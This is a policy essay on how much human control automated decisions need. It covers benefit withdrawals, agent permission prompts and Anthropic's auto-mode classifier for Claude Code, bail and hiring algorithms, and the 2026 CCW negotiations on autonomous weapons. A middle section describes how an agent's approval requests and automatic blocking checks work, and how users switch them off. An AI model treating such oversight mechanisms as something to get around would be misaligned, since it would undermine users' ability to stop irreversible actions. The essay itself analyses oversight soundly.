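| Benefit withdrawal | Oversight | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Oversight and review | Safeguards |
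| Police identification by face | Two people confirm a match unless the law waives this; live use in public is mostly illegal | Covered if it supports an administrative decision | Oversight and review | Full automation only with consent or legal authority |

All four governments leave spam filters and route planning alone, but they disagree about withdrawing benefits. If withdrawing a benefit counts as Level III in Canada, a person has to make the final decision. In the UK, software can usually withdraw the benefit, and a person reviews the case if the claimant objects. Canada's rule fits the criteria better because the loss is severe, a later correction may come too late, and many claimants lack the knowledge or energy to appeal.

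### Control without approval

An organisation can let a machine act without approval and still control it. A spam filter moves suspicious messages to a junk folder, where the user can find a misplaced invoice and move it back. Undoing mistakes works better here than approving every message, because it takes little time and the user knows which messages she was expecting. An office can hold automatic letters overnight before posting them, which gives staff a similar chance to correct mistakes.

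With alerts, a person steps in only when something unusual happens. Route-planning software might arrange thousands of journeys a day and notify a dispatcher only when one takes twice as long as expected. But whoever sets that threshold also decides what the dispatcher never sees, so somebody should check ordinary cases too.

Random sampling is a cheap way to do this. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen changes of address and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no mistakes only about one time in twenty. But the same sample would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one case in 10,000. Sampling also doesn't help people whose cases the clerk did not check. They need an easy way to appeal, and even that helps only if they notice the mistake.

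When a software agent, a program that carries out series of actions for a user, asks for approval too often, users may stop approving each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

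Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept approval requests switched on approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default on most of its subscription plans. A separate program lets ordinary actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

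These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. An approval rate of 97% could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, although paid testers in the company's own experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. The difference between commands and plans is more informative, and suggests that people still use their judgement when they receive few requests and enough information to assess them.

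The sessions without approval requests are a reason not to leave the grading entirely to users. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, but it amounts to about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample. A user who switches off every check gives up the chance to stop such actions before they happen.

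### Small harms to many people

Grading works less well when each decision does very little harm. Suppose a delivery company's software rounds every distance down, so that couriers lose four cents per delivery. A courier who makes 100 deliveries a week loses about €200 a year, and 50,000 such couriers together lose about €10 million. No single underpayment seems worth appealing, and none would rank highly if each decision were graded separately. The test in British law, for example, is whether a decision significantly affects the person concerned, and a loss of four cents does not.

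Requiring a person to approve each payment would not help much, because every payment would look normal. The company needs someone who can compare a sample of payments with the distances couriers actually travelled, change the formula and repay the money. This gives a human control over the rule instead of each decision, and it costs little even if the rule affects millions of people.

Graders therefore have to consider the total harm as well as the harm of each decision. The AI Act partly requires this, since the Commission must consider how many people a use could harm before adding it to the high-risk list. Canada's assessment tool suggests that departments review their assessments more often when a system handles many cases or affects many people. More frequent reviews make someone more likely to notice a small recurring mistake, but they do not make anyone responsible for looking for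 one.

Small harms can also fall repeatedly on the same person. One late shift is a nuisance, but a year of them may force a single parent to leave her job. A system that allocates shifts should keep enough history for a manager to see this, and workers should be able to complain about the pattern without showing that any particular shift was unreasonable.

### When a routine tool leads to a dismissal

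The other difficult case is a tool that is later used for a new purpose. Suppose a hospital uses software to send the nearest porter to each patient who needs moving. The software records when porters arrive to work out who is free, and nobody thinks it needs much oversight. A year later, a manager sorts the records by speed and dismisses the slowest porter. The software did not record that he often waited with frightened patients, or that the lift nearest his ward kept breaking down.

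The AI Act would probably not treat the tool as high-risk when it only assigned work by location. Using it to evaluate porters would make it high-risk, and the hospital would take on the developer's duties for it. But a manager who copies the arrival times into a spreadsheet might not be using an AI system to evaluate anyone, and could avoid those duties. In an American federal hospital, the new purpose would be a significant modification under the memorandum and require a new assessment. Canada's directive also requires a new assessment when a system's scope changes. Both requirements depend on somebody reporting the change, and a manager may not realize that copying the times into a spreadsheet changes how the system is used.

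It would be safer to assign risk levels to decisions than to tools. Dismissing a worker would then require a high degree of human control, whether the evidence came from a specialised rating system, a route planner or a parking barrier. Someone would have to ask the porter for his explanation and check it before deciding whether to dismiss him.

But even a careful reviewer might not be able to check it. A year later, the hospital may have no record of when the lift was broken, and the patients will have gone home. The hospital could prevent this by deleting individual arrival times after a few days, or by barring managers from using them in disciplinary cases. If it wants to keep the times for disciplinary use, it should let porters see the records and add explanations from the start, while they still remember why they were late.

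## The case for judging results, not who decides

Supporters of the fifth position think a person should decide only where that leads to better decisions. They would let the hospital dismiss the porter without a human decision if it could show that software made fewer unfair dismissals than managers do. They compare machines with the people who actually do the job, who get tired, hold grudges and disagree with one another. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used machine learning to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under local pressure, the city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often.

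### Soldiers and machines

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, makes this argument about weapons. Arkin, whose research the US Army has helped to fund, expects machines to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. Like the United States in its checkpoint example, he argues that a robot can risk waiting, so its commander can forbid it to fire until the target has been identified with near certainty. A robot also does not panic or seek revenge for a dead friend.

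Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could avoid that habit, combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and report abuses by the soldiers around it.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% said they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be higher.

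This is only half of a comparison, because Arkin gave no results for autonomous weapons. He wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed, and listed recognizing noncombatants among the unsolved problems. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but no public study appears to have compared the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers in similar fighting.

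Emotions can also prevent killing. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned those figures, but if they are roughly right, many soldiers hold back when the law would let them shoot. A robot would fire whenever its rules allowed it. Arkin's defenders can answer that commanders could write stricter rules, though an army under pressure might loosen them for every robot at once.

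War makes it hard to collect the results needed to compare machines with soldiers. A dead man's body may not show whether he was fighting, and the army that killed him may control both the ground and the records. If a weapon does not fire at someone, nobody may ever learn whether that person was a civilian. Defenders of judging by results reply that a machine can store what its sensors detected and which rule led it to fire, while a frightened soldier may remember little. Armies could also test weapons in staged battles where actors surrender or lie wounded. Both the records and the tests would help if governments let outsiders see the data, but an enemy who learns what the weapon looks for can quickly make old test results useless. It is much easier to count how many incoming missiles a ship's gun destroys, so a standard based on results already suits defensive guns better than weapons that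 search for people.

### New York's bail decisions

Courts keep better records than armies. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and records show whether a released defendant came back to court or was arrested again. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used cases from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges with software. The software combined many small decision trees, each of which sorted defendants by a few facts and corrected the errors of earlier trees. It used only information that judges also had at the hearing.

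But the courts know only what released defendants did. If a judge jailed a man whom the software would have released, there is no record of whether he would have returned to court. The judge may also have had a good reason that is missing from the data, such as a threat the man shouted in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a way to compare software with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. They used the fact that judges receive cases more or less at random but differ in how many people they release. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The random assignment makes their defendants similar on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct they know, and let the software choose the 10 riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 cause less trouble than the 80 whom the strict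 judge released, the software has chosen better than the strict judge.

That method can only test jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if software made every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, and they then checked how much the results depended on that assumption. In one simulation, software could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The main outcome behind these figures is failure to return to court, which New York's judges have to predict, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024).

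A judge may have other concerns too. She might accept the risk of a missed court date but not of an assault, or worry about jailing too many Black defendants. Software designed to improve a single measure could look better only because it ignored these concerns. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this and found that software could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This is strong evidence against the objections they could measure, but criminal records do not capture everything a judge might weigh, such as whether anyone else can look after a defendant's children.

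The simulation also tested only one carefully built model, so it does not show how well the products that courts buy perform. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS uses over 130 undisclosed variables, yet it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Anyone who judges by results should want courts to stop using such a tool, but its failure does not show that judges are better than the New York model.

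### Disagreement between judges

The method of the bail study works only because judges treat similar defendants differently, which is itself an argument for using software. Some of these differences are defensible, since one judge may reasonably accept more risk than another. But a judge who jails low-risk defendants while releasing high-risk ones is making a mistake however strict she is. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

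Asylum decisions can vary even more. In 2007 the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 5%. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which examines half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, suggests that if a researcher can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case, the judge may have been indifferent to the facts.

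Software could apply one standard to all the Colombians, but that standard could be wrong, as it would be if the program refused everyone. Asylum decisions are also hard to check, because a government may never learn what happened to the people it sent back. The gap in Miami is strong evidence that at least one of the judges was often wrong, but it doesn't show which one, or whether software would do better than either.

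### Experiments in hiring

An employer can at least see how the people it hires turn out. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which people chose less well than a test or software. In 2017 Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overrode the score from a job test hired workers who left sooner than those the test would have chosen. In 2020 Cowgill found that software for screening CVs selected better candidates than human reviewers and gave more interviews to people with unconventional backgrounds. Length of employment is an imperfect measure, since a manager might knowingly hire someone brilliant who will leave within two years. But managers who claim to have seen something the test missed should be able to show some benefit from it.

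More recent experiments have tested AI as an interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

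Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there a month later, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The AI's interviews were more consistent than the human ones but still adapted to each applicant, and they produced more information relevant to hiring. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review its notes.

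This is good evidence for letting a machine ask the questions, at least for jobs like these, but it does not show that a machine should choose whom to hire, because people made all the hiring decisions.

Aka and colleagues tested what an AI interview adds to a CV. For four technical jobs, 1,108 applicants completed an interview with software from a recruitment platform that employed two of the researchers. Some recruiters saw only the CVs and a score based on them, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one job, found a gap of 20 percentage points, but the margin of error included no difference. The researchers had no data on how well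 anyone later did the job.

About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. In another experiment that Aka and colleagues describe, Avery and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53% and especially discouraged women and the most qualified applicants. An employer that measures only the people it interviews would miss this loss, just as courts cannot see what jailed defendants would have done if released.

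### One model, many employers

Faulty hiring software can reject the same people at dozens of companies, while a prejudiced manager can reject them at only one. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about four million applications to 156 employers that used software from one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. It recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those applicants.

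Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's applicants were fictional, and real ones may differ more in ability. But it suggests that shared software makes it harder to escape a bad assessment by applying elsewhere.

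The software's overall results also looked fairer than its results for some positions. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which passes the usual American test because the lower rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants. Anyone who judges software by its results has to decide which results to combine, and a supplier has an interest in choosing the combination that makes its software look best.

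Defenders of software have two good answers. One is that replacing it might only change who gets rejected. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people shut out by shared software can reasonably object only if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion instead of moving it to others. The other is that researchers can rerun software. Bommasani and colleagues calculated how every applicant would have fared at every position, and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. Nobody could ask hundreds of managers to reconsider three million people. Once researchers find a fault, the supplier can correct it for every employer at once, but outsiders can find faults only if they can get the data.

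### Huq's alternative

Huq argues that the law should require better machines instead of human decisions. He writes about governments, not private employers, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must perform as well as others of its kind. Its use must also be consistent with due process, privacy and equality, though Huq admits that exactly what this requires still has to be worked out. Many tools that governments now use would not meet this standard.

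Huq considers the main reasons for wanting a person to decide and finds none of them sufficient. American constitutional law guarantees a process that keeps errors acceptably rare, not a correct result in every case, and software often makes fewer errors than people. He answers the objection that a machine gives no reasons by arguing that its designers supplied reasons when they chose its purpose and data. Software is also criticised for treating people as statistics, but he points out that it can use facts about an individual and that human judges generalise too.

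He also does not think that letting people appeal to a human necessarily helps. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers give in, the appeals make the grades less accurate overall. The article recommends reviewing the performance of the whole system in addition to individual complaints. That would help people who never appeal, but a student with a wrong grade still needs someone to correct it.

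Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what is easy to quantify, which changes the decision itself. In the porter's case, a question about how well he looked after patients became a question about how fast he walked. Huq largely accepts the point. He thinks governments should not let machines evaluate employees where no good measure of job performance exists. He also excludes decisions that require moral judgement. That could cover many dismissals, since a manager often has to decide both what an employee did and what he deserves.

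Huq also distinguishes between predicting what people will do and blaming them for what they have done. Suppose that nine in ten couriers who stop for forty minutes during a delivery have stolen the meal. This might justify checking such deliveries more often, but it is poor evidence against the courier who stopped to help a cyclist, because the software would have flagged him whether or not he stole the meal. A call to the hospital would help establish whether he did. Punishing people on evidence that would look the same if they were innocent also gives them little reason to be honest.

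Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, because most government tools make predictions and a machine could use evidence about the individual. A company that wanted software to dismiss couriers for theft would at least have to give it evidence about each courier. It would also have to investigate a random sample of dismissals, because if it counted only successful appeals as errors, it would treat the dismissal of every honest courier who gave up as correct.

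## How much control over a weapon is enough

Armies publish too little about their weapons' mistakes for anyone to judge the weapons by results, so governments have spent more than a decade arguing about human control instead. Nearly all say people must keep control. Austria, Brazil and many others want human control to become a separate legal standard. Russia, Turkey and the United States would accept, at most, a description of the control that international humanitarian law (IHL) already implies.

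Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone over a wide plain without knowing what is there or being able to recall it, and the drone happens to destroy two enemy tanks and nothing else. If the law set a separate standard of human control, the launch itself would be illegal. Without that standard, a critic would have to show that the launch breached an existing duty, such as the duty to take precautions, and the army could argue in its defence that the drone hit only enemy tanks.

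### From the first talks to a consensus report

The CCW talks began in 2014 with informal meetings of experts. A formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over and agreed on principles for these weapons in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. One principle is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

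These principles were not legally binding. In December 2021 most governments at the convention's Sixth Review Conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty. But decisions under the convention require consensus, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

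In 2023 governments gave the group the more definite task of agreeing on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so delegations could work on the wording without first deciding whether it would bind them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. He told a United Nations meeting that the group spent 30 days in formal session on the work, ten a year for three years.

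By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, but delegations still disagreed about what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" meant. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might never reach consensus, and that even if it did, treaty negotiations might not start until after 2026. The group reached consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but its report is officially dated 4 September because the chair had suspended the last meeting and stopped the clock.

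### Which weapons the report covers

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if the weapon only damages objects.

The final report's paragraph 25 covers any system that "is capable of" working this way. Before the group adopted it, the chair put on record that the description does not depend on a weapon's purpose or main function, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Delegations had considered definitions based on purpose or main function but had not adopted them. A government therefore cannot exempt a drone by saying it was built to wait for an operator's approval if the drone could also attack without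 that approval. The rest of the report then applies to the drone, but this alone does not ban it.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer identifies a column of six tanks and her missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the missiles apparently fall outside the description because she has chosen the targets. They fall within it if she sets them to search a district for any tanks, because the missiles then select the targets.

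### Paragraph 36 and the prohibitions

The dispute over control centred on paragraph 36. The earlier version, in the December draft, described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Both sides could accept that wording because supporters of a new standard could stress that control is needed, while opponents could stress that it is needed only to comply with the law.

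Delegates disagreed about the wording, including the order of the words. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the text had to keep human control because a court would otherwise struggle to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States wanted more flexibility over how people exercise judgement.

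After the changes, the chair and Turkey both spoke of "control and human judgment". In that word order, "human" clearly describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. A government could argue that software that keeps a drone inside its search area supplies the control, while a person supplies judgement at some other point. Turkey's statement that the phrase adds nothing to existing law makes such arguments more likely. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the report as affirming that the law requires human control.

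The prohibitions are less contentious because they mostly repeat existing law. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason
- have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL"
- attack civilians or civilian objects

The final report keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The rule on anticipating effects would help most, because a commander who does not know what a weapon will do cannot show that she followed it. But the words "as required by IHL" leave the original dispute unresolved, since governments disagree about how much foresight IHL requires. The report does not adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

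### What delegations cut

On 3 September, a day and a half before the deadline, the chair circulated a shorter draft. Switzerland called it the minimum on which the group could build and warned against weakening it further, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegations still weakened it further, and all of them accepted the result. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

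Some of the cuts removed language that had been in the December draft:

- **Ethics.** The draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assess a weapon's effects. Without it, the report has no place for the objection that an attack can be lawful and still wrong because nobody considered the person it killed.
- **Design and development.** States had to take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons as well as when using them. This matters because an officer in the field cannot repair software that its developers trained on the wrong images.
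- **Manufacture and transfer.** States were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.
- **Other international law.** The draft required compliance with international law, "in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says the final report covers only IHL. That would leave out human rights law, which matters most if police use the weapons outside a war.

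The words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" were not in the December draft, but by July 2026 they were in paragraph 39(c). The ICRC supported that paragraph because it helped to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Some delegations objected that the words are not agreed terms in IHL and that governments interpret them differently. The chair added explanations of what the words meant, but the final report did not include the words.

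The chair said the report requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. On 3 September he had changed similar wording because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a weapon. The change is realistic but weakens the rule. A weapon might count as understandable because an engineer could follow its manual, even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read the manual.

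The report still has value after the cuts. It describes autonomous weapons in more detail than governments had agreed on three years earlier, and governments must still review new weapons under any legal duties they already have. But nearly everything that delegations removed was guidance for designers or commanders on what control requires in practice, which is the part governments disagree about.

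### How limits replace approval

The December draft recommended that states control autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Docherty found the same limits in the draft that delegations were discussing in September. The ICRC argues that such limits let operators keep control and judgement over the use of force. None of these limits requires a person to approve each shot, and each gives the commander a different kind of control.

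A limit on target types determines what the weapon may mistake for a target. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, before launch people choose the criteria that define a category of targets, build the profile that the software compares with its sensor data, and set the minimum confidence for a match. If they require 99% confidence instead of 90%, the weapon will probably attack fewer civilian vehicles but miss more enemy ones. A profile also works better if few civilian objects resemble it, as with a military radar's signal.

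Limiting the area where a weapon can operate lets the commander find out what else is there. Her staff can study photographs of a small valley and ask local people which farms are occupied, but they cannot do this for half a province.

A limit on duration keeps that information from becoming outdated. If the weapon stops after twenty minutes, someone has to look at the area again before sending another.

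A limit on the number of attacks restricts the damage a weapon can do before a person learns that something is wrong. If a drone can strike once and must then return or destroy itself, its operator can look at what it hit before launching another. A drone that carries ten small bombs could make the same mistake ten times.

Being able to deactivate a weapon helps when circumstances change unexpectedly, for example when the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The December draft called for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon nobody could deactivate would satisfy the draft as long as it eventually destroyed itself. Self-destruction protects people who might otherwise find the weapon later, but it doesn't protect a school bus that drives into the area before the weapon destroys itself.

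These limits work only if the weapon cannot change them. The December draft therefore recommended that a system not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Turkey reads the final report as still letting a weapon navigate and protect itself. Letting it steer around a hill seems reasonable, but "self-protection" is more worrying if it lets a drone attack people who shoot at it, because they may not be on its list of targets.

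Even within narrow limits, a weapon's sensors determine exactly what it strikes, when and where, as Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) points out. How much control the limits give a commander therefore depends on what is inside them.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the limits can matter. Suppose a drone searches for rocket launchers in countryside with 3 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software wrongly identifies 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines as launchers.

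If the drone searches 100 square kilometres, it examines 300 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 300 × 0.01 = 3. If it searches only 4 square kilometres with equally accurate software, it examines 12 civilian vehicles, and the expected number falls to 0.12, or about one mistaken attack in every eight missions.

If the drone may attack only once, it can hit at most one civilian vehicle, but the larger area is still dangerous. If there is no launcher in the area, the drone will attack a civilian vehicle unless it classifies all 300 correctly. The chance of a mistaken attack is therefore 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, compared with about 11% over 4 square kilometres.

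The drone might find a real launcher before it makes a mistake. Suppose there is one launcher, the software will recognise it, and the drone comes across the vehicles in random order. The chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle first is still about 68% over 100 square kilometres, but falls to about 6% over 4 square kilometres.

| | 100 square kilometres | 4 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
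| Civilian vehicles examined | 300 | 12 |
| Expected mistaken attacks with no cap | 3 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a mistaken attack with a cap of one, no launcher present | 95% | 11% |
| Chance of a mistaken attack with a cap of one, one launcher present | 68% | 6% |

The cap prevents the drone from hitting several civilian vehicles, while the smaller area makes it unlikely to hit any.

A long search can undo the benefit of a small area. If another 12 civilian vehicles drive into the 4 square kilometres every hour, the drone will have examined 132 after ten hours. Without a cap, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from 0.12 to 1.32.

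The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they may not be. The software might be right about almost every vehicle but always mistake one model of flatbed lorry for a launcher. If a convoy of 12 such lorries were carrying vegetables, a drone with enough bombs could attack all of them. A cap is most valuable against this kind of fault, because the average error rate does not reveal it.

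Opponents of a new legal standard could accept all of this and say that a commander who knew these numbers and still sent the drone over 100 square kilometres would already be breaking IHL. That is probably right, but she needs to know the numbers. Her staff can count the traffic, but the 1% error rate has to come from tests in similar terrain and weather. If she assumed a rate of 0.1%, she would expect 0.3 mistaken attacks over the larger area instead of 3, and the mission would look much more acceptable. It therefore matters that delegations removed predictability and reliability from the report.

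The arithmetic also cannot determine whether 0.12 is low enough. A commander might reasonably accept that risk to stop a launcher about to fire at a town, but reject it if the launcher has no rockets.

### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a treaty, in the form of a new protocol to the CCW. The group would meet in 2027 for three sessions totalling 25 days and would have to submit a draft by the end of that year. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions but required negotiators to build on the September report (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The United States instead proposed a five-year process to draft non-binding guidelines (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026).

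The seven had a large majority behind them. On 29 October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* listed the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine countries abstained, including China, which says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

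Support for a treaty had also grown within the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The number passed 95 during the November conference, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. These counts measure slightly different things, but the rise is clear. The added support made little difference to the result because the convention works by consensus and the General Assembly cannot overrule it.

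The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Reuters reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. One of those words was "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

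Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group will work on the accord in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This is a somewhat stronger commitment than in 2021, when the conference used "elaborate" only for "possible measures".

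The new mandate still favours those who think existing law is enough. According to A News, the instrument is to address the "application and implementation" of IHL to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States can argue that this means only explaining existing law. Austria can reply that applying a general duty to a new weapon sometimes requires a specific rule. If they still disagree in 2028, any member of the group can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

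Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines after talks in the convention produced only restrictions. Russia could not block a treaty negotiated this way, but it would not have to join either. The mines treaty still influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States, for example, never ratified it but gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect, though governments may be more reluctant to give up a new weapon than one they were already using less.

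### What would settle the dispute

A binding treaty would not by itself determine how much control is enough. If a protocol required "context-appropriate" control, Russia and Austria could still disagree in every context about how much control was appropriate. There would be less room for disagreement if governments agreed on limits for particular types of weapon.

For example, a ship's gun might be allowed to operate for weeks at sea, but only against objects approaching the ship at the speed of a missile. A drone that attacks radars might be limited to an hour over an area that staff had checked for civilian signals similar to those of the target radars. A drone that attacks vehicles might be limited to ten minutes, a few square kilometres and one attack. Once governments had accepted such limits, it would matter much less whether lawyers called them a new standard or an interpretation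 of the old one.

The CCW already contains limits of this kind. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Governments did not have to agree on a theory of human control to set those limits. For autonomous weapons, they could start with the realistic scenarios that UNIDIR discussed with delegates in four workshops during the September talks, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

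Commanders have two reasonable objections to fixed limits. One is that 4 square kilometres may be too large an area in a suburb and needlessly small in a desert. A treaty could address this by tying the permitted area to the number of civilians or civilian vehicles in it. The other is that an enemy who knows that drones stop after ten minutes can hide until the time runs out. Governments could reduce that problem by publishing only the maximum and keeping the settings for each mission secret.

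Verification is harder. The CCW has no inspectors, and the December draft did not propose any. The draft relied on states to review their own weapons and investigate incidents themselves, and encouraged them to exchange information. Turkey said in September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Even a government that handed over its code could not easily prove that its drones ran the same version in battle.

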